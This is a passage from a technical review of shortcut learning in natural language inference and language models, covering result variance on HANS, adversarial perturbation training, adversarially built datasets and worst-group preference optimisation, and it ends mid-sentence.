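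Results vary more when pretraining is repeated as well as fine-tuning. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times from different random starting points. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained BERT agreed on 88% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, compared with 82% for two models from different pretraining runs. A result from a single released version of BERT may therefore not hold for other models pretrained the same way.

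The overall HANS score is steadier because it averages six categories, and five of them vary much less. A standard deviation of 12 points in one category adds only about 2 points to the overall standard deviation. In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base ten times on SNLI and MultiNLI together. The overall HANS score averaged 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points and a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst runs.

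They also explain why HANS is so unstable despite having 30,000 examples. The variance of a model's accuracy on n examples splits into two parts:

variance of accuracy = (1 / n²) × { sum of the variances of single predictions + sum of the covariances between predictions }

If the predictions varied independently, the covariances would be zero and the standard deviation would be at most 0.5 / √30,000, or 0.3 points. The observed 1.5 points is five times as large, so nearly all of the variance must come from predictions that change together. This is expected with a test set built from templates, because a model that learns how passives work gets a whole block of examples right at once.

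MultiNLI accuracy is little help in choosing a run that does well on special test sets such as HANS. Zhou and colleagues tracked scores throughout training and found correlations above 0.95 among the standard test sets, but much lower correlations between the standard and special sets. HANS scores also fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, while MultiNLI scores rose smoothly.

Pereira and colleagues give one score per method and don't report the spread between runs. If each score comes from a single run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The gains over standard training are then three to five times as large as that standard deviation, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The 0.5-point difference between FreeLB and virtual adversarial training is too small to distinguish from chance, and the 3.3-point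 difference between virtual and targeted training could well be due to chance too.

The true noise may be larger. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports a standard deviation on HANS of 2.6 points for standard BERT-base and 5.9 for a model trained on data filtered and extended to weaken shortcuts. A method that raises the average can evidently make results vary more. If the standard deviation were 2.6 points, FreeLB's gain would be less than twice the standard deviation of the difference.

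### Differences between set-ups

Variation between laboratories is a bigger problem than variation between runs. These are the HANS scores of BERT-base with standard training in eight papers, including *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019), a study of methods that train against a known shortcut:

| Source | HANS accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* | 54.4 | 2.6 |
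| Pereira and colleagues | 55.4 | not given |
| McCoy and colleagues (average of the six categories) | 57 | not given |
| *Mind the Trade-off* | 61.1 | 1.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues (also trained on SNLI) | 62.3 | 1.5 |
| *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* | 62.4 | not given |
| Tu and colleagues | 62.5 | not given |
| Korakakis and Vlachos | 62.6 | not given |

The BERT baselines span 8.2 points, more than the gain from either FreeLB or virtual adversarial training. Both methods only raised BERT to the level that several other teams reached without adversarial training. Targeted training scored 3.2 points above the highest baseline.

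The comparison is still valid, because the fair baseline for a method is standard training in the same set-up. But some ordinary change, such as a different learning rate or more passes through the data, might have produced much of the same gain. The number of passes cannot fully explain the range, however, because McCoy and colleagues used three passes and averaged 57%, while *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* reports 62.4% with BERT's default settings. A convincing test would apply perturbation training to one of the stronger baselines and repeat each method at least ten times.

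The evidence for a general benefit is better. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large five times per method and reported the medians. On RTE, a small inference task, accuracy rose from 85.6% with standard training to 88.1% with FreeLB. On CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the score rose from 67.6 to 71.1. Repeated runs are important on small datasets like these. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance across five seeds of 12.8 on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and only 0.07 on QQP, equivalent to standard deviations of 3.6 and 0.3 points.

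### Why perturbations can strengthen a shortcut

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show with a linear model how the same objective can increase reliance on spurious features. In their setting, the correct answer is:

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W

The input X contains core features and spurious features, which are correlated with the core ones but add no information. The weight vector θ_opt gives weight only to the core features, ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, and W is random noise. The model predicts ⟨X, θ⟩, and training should find θ = θ_opt.

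An adversary that shifts the features by δ changes the prediction by ⟨δ, θ⟩. The largest change it can cause is ε‖θ‖_q, where ‖θ‖_q is a measure of the size of the weights called the dual norm. The adversary can always choose a direction that makes the error bigger, so the squared error on one example becomes:

(|Y − ⟨X, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q)²

If the features and the noise follow normal distributions, the average of this over all examples has a closed form:

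L(θ) = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

The constants are c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36. When ε = 0, the formula reduces to σ_θ², the average squared error without an attack, which is the loss used in ordinary training. With a larger ε, the size of the weights matters more, and the best θ is generally no longer θ_opt.

Suppose there is one core feature and one spurious feature, and both equal the label exactly. The weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, predict as well as (½, ½), which use both equally. Under attack, the dual norm decides between them, and it depends on how the limit ε measures the perturbation:

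| Limit | What it restricts | Dual norm | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Sum of the shifts to all features | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of squared shifts | Square root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest shift to any one feature | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, which caps the combined size of the changes to all features, using the spurious feature makes the model harder to attack. If the model uses only the core feature, the adversary can concentrate the whole perturbation on it. If the model uses both, the adversary has to divide the perturbation between them or leave one untouched. This advantage disappears under an ℓ∞ limit, which caps only the largest absolute change, because the adversary can shift every feature by the full ε at once.

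Real shortcuts are less reliable than this, so a model has to give up some accuracy to gain protection from the attack. Let the spurious feature equal the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and let W have a standard deviation of 0.1. Without an attack, the average squared error is 0.01 for (1, 0) and 0.02 for (½, ½), so ordinary training favours the core feature. Under an ℓ2 limit with ε = 0.3, the closed form gives 0.148 for (1, 0) and 0.113 for (½, ½). The equal weights have the lower error once ε exceeds 0.14.

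The scale of the features also matters. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the label, a weight of ⅓ on it is enough to predict the label. The weights (0, ⅓) sum to ⅓, compared with 1 for (1, 0), so an ℓ∞ attack moves the prediction only a third as far. The model then does best by ignoring the core feature, because the adversary can obscure that feature but cannot shift the spurious one far enough to hide its value.

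Moayeri and colleagues confirmed this pattern numerically in a model with two core and three spurious features. As ε grew, the share of the weights on spurious features rose under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. When they broke the correlation between core and spurious features, models that used all five features lost more accuracy than models limited to the core ones.

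Training a linear model on inputs perturbed by an ℓ2 attack has much the same effect as penalising its squared parameters. In Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, this penalty also lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training.

### Evidence from twenty image models

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty image classifiers trained on perturbed ImageNet images. The classifiers covered two architectures (ResNet18 and ResNet50) and both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbation limits, with five values of ε for each. The shortcut was the image background.

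One test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers had pasted objects onto new backgrounds taken either from another picture of the same class or from a random class. The gap between a model's accuracies in the two cases measures how much it relies on the background. Nine of the ten models trained on ℓ2 perturbations had a larger gap than the ordinary model with the same architecture, as did five of the ten trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. For the ResNet50 trained against the strongest ℓ2 attack (ε = 5), random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

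On Waterbirds, they froze each network and trained only a new last layer. They then measured the gap in accuracy between birds shown on their usual background and birds shown on the opposite one. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap than the ordinary model. On both datasets, the gaps grew almost steadily with ε. This trend is better evidence than the counts, since the twenty models share two architectures and are not independent.

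Perturbation training also makes image models less accurate overall, so Moayeri and colleagues tested whether these models do worse on all unusual images or only on those where the background shortcut fails. They used two harder test sets. ImageNet-C adds blur and noise to ImageNet images, which damages the object and the background alike. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places, which breaks the link between object and background. Relative to their accuracy on ImageNet, models with perturbation training did about as well as ordinary ones on ImageNet-C but worse on ObjectNet.

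The results for ℓ∞ are mixed, which is consistent with the theory if the scale of the background cue varies between datasets. When the researchers added noise to different parts of the picture, ℓ∞ models were relatively less sensitive to the object on a dataset with ten broad classes, but not on one with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers did not measure the scale of the background cue directly, but they conjecture that it is smaller when there are many similar classes, because a small change can then make a background fit another class.

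A last experiment tested whether a shortcut makes a model harder to attack. The researchers gave small photographs a faint red or green tint that matched the class with varying reliability. When they attacked the trained models with the tint still in place, models trained with a more reliable tint were more accurate, and the accuracy gap was up to four times as large as it was without an attack. A shortcut can therefore help a model resist perturbations, so perturbation training may preserve it.

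### Has the harm appeared in text?

Moayeri and colleagues tested only images, and none of the text experiments above shows this harm. But the text experiments were hardly designed to find it. Zhu and colleagues mainly measured accuracy on standard benchmarks, as did Jiang and colleagues. Pereira and colleagues ran the only direct test of a shortcut, HANS, and scores on it improved.

The theory suggests that FreeLB carries more risk, because it limits the perturbation by an ℓ2 norm over all the embeddings in a sentence, which favours spreading weight in a linear model. SMART and targeted training use an ℓ∞ limit, which should be safer unless the spurious cue is large in scale. The smoothness penalty does not avoid the problem, because the largest change in a linear model's prediction is again ε‖θ‖_q, so the penalty shrinks the same norm. The HANS scores of FreeLB (62.0%) and virtual adversarial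 training (62.5%) are too close to show any difference between the two limits.

Cues in text may well be large in scale. A negation word is either there or not, and a small shift in its embedding does not hide it. If the information needed to compare the two sentences is more fragile, perturbation training could favour the negation cue. But the shifts in these methods may be too small to disrupt either the cue or the comparison, in which case the linear theory predicts almost no effect. It is unclear which applies to BERT, because a deep network can amplify small shifts, and its features do not correspond neatly to single numbers in the embeddings.

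Altinisik and colleagues provide the closest comparison of different kinds of perturbation in text, though they did not test for shortcuts. They trained BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using either IMDB or MR, a collection of shorter reviews. They then tested it on new reviews from the same source, on Yelp reviews, and against four programs that swap words until the model makes a mistake. The table shows results for some of the methods, all in percent. Attack success is averaged over the four programs, and lower is better. The other scores are accuracies.

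| Training | Attack success, IMDB | IMDB | IMDB to Yelp | MR | MR to Yelp | Minutes, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.8 | 93.5 | 91.2 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 79 |
| Word substitution (A2T) | 59.5 | 92.6 | 90.0 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 1,601 |
| Embeddings, worst-case loss | 66.2 | 93.8 | 92.1 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 158 |
| Embeddings, smoothness penalty | 71.4 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 86.5 | 81.8 | 163 |
| Back-translation | 41.6 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 211 |

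The worst-case method belongs to the same family as FreeLB, and the smoothness penalty to the same family as SMART. Back-translation, which has no adversary, adds copies of the training reviews, machine-translated into another language and back.

Training on worst-case perturbations of the embeddings improved accuracy slightly in all four tests, but on IMDB it made the model easier to fool by swapping words. Substituting real words had the opposite effects and took ten times as long to train. An embedding adversary is strictly stronger than one that edits text only if its perturbations can be large enough to reach other words. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is stronger because it can make changes no edit could, but these results suggest that in practice its perturbations are often too small to reach other words. Perturbing embeddings seems to work mainly as regularisation and provides little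 protection against actual changes in wording.

The smoothness penalty raised accuracy on Yelp by 0.9 points after training on IMDB but lowered it by 5.3 points after training on MR, so a method can help on one unfamiliar test and hurt on another. These results do not measure whether the model relied on a shortcut, because the Yelp reviews come from a different source but do not reverse any known cue.

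Altinisik and colleagues believe that perturbing embeddings helps because individual neurons become more specialised in the task, rather than because the model memorises more. They tested this on a different task, labelling words by part of speech. A simple classifier using only the ten most relevant neurons scored 34.2% with standard training, 35.3% with the worst-case loss and 38.6% with the smoothness penalty. The differences are small, and the pattern did not hold for every part of speech. For past-tense verbs, the five words that most strongly activated the relevant neurons were all past-tense verbs under standard training, but none were under either kind of perturbation training. Specialised neurons could also represent a shortcut just as well as a core feature.

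A direct test would be to train models on MultiNLI with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits on the perturbations, several values of ε and many random seeds, and report accuracy on the negation groups and the non-entailed half of HANS. If the linear theory holds for text, accuracy on these examples should fall as ε grows, and faster under the ℓ2 limit. All the text experiments described here use BERT or similar models, so the effect of perturbation training on shortcuts in today's much larger language models is also unknown.

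## Does it help to train on examples chosen to break the shortcut?

Adversarial data can give a model new counterexamples to a shortcut, which perturbation training does not. The data may come from a rule-based program, from people writing examples to fool a live model, or from a search through existing examples. Training on such examples often fixes the failure they target with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The main objection is that the model may learn to recognise the added examples instead of learning the task.

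### Examples made by rule

McCoy and colleagues used the HANS templates to generate 30,000 new sentence pairs, which they added to MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. The new pairs covered the same thirty types as HANS but repeated none of its examples. BERT's accuracy on the pairs that break the three overlap patterns rose to 100% for each pattern, from 16%, 4% and 16%. Its accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%.

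BERT could have achieved this by memorising the thirty types. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out six types at a time and tested BERT on those. The results (accuracy in %) varied widely:

| Type left out of the added data | Does the second sentence follow? | MultiNLI only | With the other types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | No | 0 | 100 |
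| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | No | 18 | 84 |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | No | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors → The banker ran | Yes | 100 | 3 |

The fourth row shows how adversarial data can create a new shortcut. The added data still contained passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT probably learned that a passive premise never entails anything. On another team's comparative sentences, training on the full set of additions raised accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS sentences are mostly short, which may explain the difference.

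A small set of added examples can weaken a shortcut. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) swapped the subject and object in MultiNLI hypotheses and paired each original with its swapped version. For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labelled the pair "neutral". Adding 1,215 such pairs raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on the HANS pairs that break the broadest overlap pattern, and left MultiNLI accuracy at 84%. On the subject-object swaps in HANS, BERT got 53% right with 101 added pairs and all of them right with 405.

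The benefit extended to sentences the rule had not produced. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on pairs with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on pairs with relative clauses, but was only 13% on passives. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represents much of the relevant grammar after pretraining, but that training on MultiNLI does too little to make it use that grammar. BERT also became less accurate on pairs where the overlap shortcut gives the right answer, until it was about as accurate on those as on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong one.

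Examples made by rules can also fail to correct the weakness they target. In *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, Verma and Raithel (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to check statements about clinical trials, adding 355 examples in which an altered statement had the opposite label. The added examples did not help on test statements with contradictory numbers, but they helped somewhat on statements that expressed the same numbers differently.

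### A slightly different distractor

The clearest evidence for the objection comes from reading comprehension. In the SQuAD dataset, a model answers a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of each paragraph that resembles the question but does not answer it:

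1. Change some words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Choose a fake answer of the right type, such as "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and reject sentences that contradict the true answer. Then use the version that hurts the model most.

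Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which measures how far the chosen words overlap with the right answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Jia and Liang then trained one of the models, BiDAF, on the original data plus a distractor for every training example, leaving out the costly fourth step. They tested it on the original attack and on a variant that put the distractor at the start of the paragraph and drew on different fake answers. The F1 scores were:

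| Test paragraphs | Ordinary training | Training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Distractor at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| Distractor at the start, new fake answers | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Training on adversarial examples raised BiDAF's score by 35.6 points against the attack used in training, but by only 4.9 against the variant. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. BiDAF is older than BERT and lacks its pretraining. Min and colleagues found wider transfer with BERT, which suggests that a pretrained model might do better, but its failures on passives show that pretraining doesn't remove the problem.

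### People writing against a live model

People can vary their attacks more than a rule can. For Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, crowd workers tried to fool a model over three rounds:

1. A writer receives a passage and a label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
2. The model predicts a label. If it is right, the writer tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in the others.
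3. If the model is wrong, two other people check the writer's label, and a third settles any disagreement.
4. The researchers train a stronger model on the new data and existing datasets, and the next round starts against that model.

The first round used BERT-large. The other two used several RoBERTa models and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. The third round added news, fiction, speech and instructions to the Wikipedia passages. The training data contain 162,865 pairs, including those that failed to fool the model, while the test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

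The table shows BERT's accuracy (in %) as Nie and colleagues added each round to SNLI and MultiNLI. Guessing would score 33%. The zero is by design, because the first round's test set consists of this model's errors.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| + round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 91.3 | 86.3 |
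| + round 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| + round 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

Training on the first round's data helped little on later rounds, raising accuracy by 3.7 points on the second and 0.5 points on the third. The second round's data, however, raised accuracy on the first by 13.1 points. These results favour collecting data in repeated rounds over collecting a single large batch.

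Training on adversarial pairs helps even when the amount of data stays fixed. Nie and colleagues replaced ordinary pairs with the same number of adversarial ones, and RoBERTa gained 27.5, 16.8 and 14.9 points on the three rounds, while its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by at most half a point.

But the new data did little about the best-known shortcuts. On a set of stress tests, the data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning and from 81.6% to 85.9% on antonyms. Accuracy barely changed on the negation test (61.9% to 62.2%) and the word-overlap test (67.9% to 67.4%). Evidently, people who are free to attack a model in any way don't produce enough examples that break a particular shortcut.

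Adversarial NLI also has artefacts of its own. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% on the second round and 42.8% on the third, close to the 48.9% and 44.4% scored by the model that also saw the passages. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on these tests, so the cues must come mostly from the new data. Nie and colleagues reply that the tests are very hard and that models can learn the task from the data, because RoBERTa trained on Adversarial NLI alone scored 86.3% on MultiNLI. It scored 83.5% on SNLI, compared with 92.6% when trained on the full mixture, which is a good reason to mix sources.

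Nie and colleagues also kept some writers out of the training data to see whether models learn individual writing habits. RoBERTa scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on these unseen writers, a difference they call negligible. Without the adversarial data, though, it had scored slightly higher on the unseen writers (33.7%) than overall (32.8%). Adding that data therefore raised its score by 20.9 points overall but by 16.0 on the unseen writers. Most of the gain carried over to new writers, but some of it was probably specific to the people who wrote the training examples.

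### Keeping only the examples that are hard to predict

Adversarial filtering creates nothing new. Just Train Twice repeats the examples a model gets wrong; filtering deletes the ones it gets right too easily. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, use it to compute a representation of every other example, and set that tenth aside.
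2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, provided they are above a threshold, and return to step 2 with the rest.

An example that the classifiers get right 19 times out of 20 scores 0.95 and is likely to be removed. The assumption is that a simple classifier that predicts the label so reliably is probably using an artefact.

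Filtering cut SNLI from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. RoBERTa-large then had these accuracies (in %) on the HANS pairs that break the shortcut:

| Training data | Any word overlap | Unbroken stretch | Complete clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Training on the filtered set gave better results than training on the full set, with a third of the data, although the algorithm was given no information about word overlap. The last gain is uncertain because the filtered model's standard deviation there was 15 points. On seven other diagnostic and stress tests, the two models scored within 3 points of each other, and each was ahead on some. Filtering helped on Adversarial NLI, where Le Bras and colleagues first trained the models further on each round's data. The model that started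 from filtered SNLI then scored 65.1%, 49.1% and 52.8% on the three rounds, compared with 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% for the one that started from all of SNLI.

Le Bras and colleagues also filtered more strictly, down to 92,000 pairs, to make a harder benchmark. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on ordinary SNLI and 62.6% when trained and tested on the filtered data. This drop measures how hard the remaining pairs are, not how filtered training affects accuracy on ordinary pairs. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filter had removed many pairs that are easy for legitimate reasons. A hypothesis-only model still scored 48.5%, so some artefacts survived.

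### Pairs that differ only in what matters

Counterfactual data address the objection more directly, because people edit an existing example just enough to change its label, so the two versions share a topic, a style and most of their words. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised either the premise or the hypothesis of about 1,670 SNLI pairs to fit each of the other labels, which gave 8,300 pairs in total.

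A model trained on these scored 67.1% on revised test pairs, compared with 55.4% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs and 64.3% for one trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs. On ordinary test pairs it scored 73.5%, 4.3 points below the model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. The edits also made the hypothesis alone much less informative. Retraining a hypothesis-only classifier on the combined data cut its accuracy on SNLI from 69% to 44%.

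However, the revised test pairs came from the same kind of editing as the training pairs, which may have inflated the gain. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports this suspicion for sentiment classification. It compares training on human edits with training on machine-generated counterfactuals that may change more of the text. The human edits worked better on human-edited test reviews, but the generated counterfactuals worked better on most out-of-distribution datasets.

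*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) explains how small edits can backfire. Suppose two core features and a shortcut all indicate the label, and an editor changes only one of the core features:

| | Core feature A | Core feature B | Shortcut | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Edited | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Across this pair, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but neither does core feature B. A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on A and ignore both B and the shortcut. For example, if crowd workers always created contradictions by changing a number, a model trained on their edits could learn to ignore antonyms. The edits in counterfactual data therefore need to be varied as well as small.

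### When only the training data can change

Companies that sell access to a closed-source model often let customers fine-tune it on their own examples but not change the loss, so customers can't use group DRO or adversarial classifiers. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution), Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested what the choice of training data can achieve alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R on 10,000 SNLI pairs, which costs about $5 for GPT-4o-mini.

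The eleven out-of-distribution tests fall into two groups by difficulty. The six hard tests, on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, include the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. The five standard tests include MultiNLI and FEVER. Ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on SNLI from 85.0% to 92.5%, but lowered its average from 64.8% to 59.6% on the hard tests and from 83.0% to 79.6% on the standard ones. Gemini's average fell from 76.9% to 65.9% on the hard tests but rose by 2.2 points on the standard ones. Doubling the number of SNLI pairs did not help GPT-4o-mini on either group.

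Stacey and colleagues then replaced up to 15% of the 10,000 pairs, keeping the balance of labels. Four of their strategies use existing SNLI pairs:

- **Uncertainty:** choose pairs on which the fine-tuned model spreads its probability most evenly over the three labels.
- **Difficulty:** have the model rate pairs from 1 to 10 and choose the hardest.
- **Errors:** choose pairs the fine-tuned model gets wrong.
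- **Joined hypotheses:** combine three hypotheses about the same premise. The result is a contradiction if any of them is, otherwise neutral if any of them is, and otherwise an entailment.

The other strategies add pairs that the model itself writes on a wide range of subjects. Labels are a weak point of such data. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, found that training a very small BERT on generated labels cut its MultiNLI accuracy from 54.2% to 45.6%. Stacey and colleagues therefore kept a generated pair only if eight separate predictions of its label agreed. The accuracies for GPT-4o-mini (in %), averaged over five runs, were:

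| Replacement pairs | SNLI | Hard tests | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Random | 92.6 | 59.5 | 79.2 |
| Errors | 92.3 | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| Difficulty | 92.7 | 60.5 | 79.9 |
| Joined hypotheses | 92.6 | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Uncertainty | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Generated, short and simple | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Generated, long and complex | 92.3 | 60.9 | 82.2 |

Training on hard examples improved results on hard tests, while training on varied but simple ones improved results on standard tests. Only the long, complex generated pairs, whose hypotheses relate to several parts of a four-sentence premise, brought a statistically significant gain on both. Gemini gained even more from them, improving by 2.8 points on the hard tests and 2.2 on the standard ones. Command R lost 1.2 points on the hard tests, though its generated pairs came from GPT-4o-mini.

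The gain from uncertainty was not significant with five runs, so Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with twenty. The average on the hard tests rose from 59.6% to 60.5%, which was significant but smaller than the first estimate. About four-fifths of this gain came from one test, in which the model judges which of two events is more likely to be the cause or effect of a third. Accuracy on that test rose from 56.5% to 60.9%, where guessing would score 50%. On the Adversarial NLI rounds, the changes were between zero and 0.8 points.

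Wrong labels help to explain why training on the model's errors failed. One of the researchers checked 50 pairs per strategy and disagreed with the label of 54% of the errors, 24% of the uncertain pairs and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Keeping only the uncertain pairs that the model got right, to avoid wrong labels, removed the benefit on the hard tests. Replacing more than the original 15% of the data with uncertain pairs did not improve results on those tests further.

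Stacey and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on MultiNLI, which is more varied than SNLI. Uncertain pairs still raised scores on the hard tests by 1.4 points, and complex generated pairs raised them by 1.6. Neither made much difference on the standard tests.

Fine-tuning on SNLI lowered scores on the hard tests, and no strategy fully restored them. GPT-4o-mini's best average after fine-tuning was 61.1%, compared with 64.8% before, and Gemini's was 68.7%, compared with 76.9%. Someone who expects unfamiliar and difficult inputs may therefore do better not to fine-tune on SNLI at all. It is unclear how much the strategies reduced reliance on shortcuts, because none of the eleven tests isolates a known shortcut the way HANS does.

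## Do worst-group objectives help today's large language models?

Researchers have adapted the worst-group objective to the later stages of training a large language model, when it learns from human preferences or from answers that a program can check. These methods have improved results on hard maths problems and in comparisons of chatbot answers, but few of the experiments involve a known shortcut. In one experiment that does, a worst-case method reduced the harm from preference data that favoured short summaries, though its designers had to know about the shortcut in advance.

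### Shortcuts after post-training

Post-training turns a model of general text into an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares three common methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

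The researchers built nine training sets for three kinds of task: answering questions about a passage, solving school maths problems, and writing text under constraints. The good answers in some sets contained an unnecessary word or date that the rejected ones lacked, while in others they covered only a narrow part of the task. Either 10% or 90% of the examples had the spurious pattern. The table shows accuracy (in %), first at the 10% level and then at the 90% level, averaged over Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

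| Task and pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, extra word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Maths, all answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Passages, extra word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Passages, extra date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Passages, answer never near the start | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
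| Passages, always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Writing, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

(On the other two writing tasks, accuracy was close to zero in most cases at both levels.)

Extra words and dates changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points, but the models may still have learned to include them. The tests scored only whether an answer was correct, and a model that puts a date in every answer can still be correct. Narrow training data lowered scores more, especially with SFT, and using a larger model did not prevent this. When most of the good answers in the training data were "no answer", SFT lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 47.2% to 7.0%, while DPO lowered it by only 1.5 points.

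The researchers conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths and that SFT is better for questions about passages. However, SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO made one, with a learning rate nearly seven times lower. DPO may look stable partly because it changed the models less. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of settings, so the small differences could be noise.

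*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a simpler case. Its training data contain positive restaurant reviews that mention the ambience and negative ones that do not, and the model learns to predict a positive review whenever the ambience comes up. Group DRO could not help here, because the data contain no negative reviews that mention the ambience and no positive ones that omit it, so there are no counterexamples to upweight. Such problems can also arise outside fine-tuning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that language models doing arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols fall back on associations they have already learned.

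### When the groups are people

DPO has a loss for each pair of answers, so it can use a worst-group objective with little change. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, give the DPO loss as:

loss = −log σ( β × { log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)] } )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

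*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies this to groups with different preferences. The objective is:

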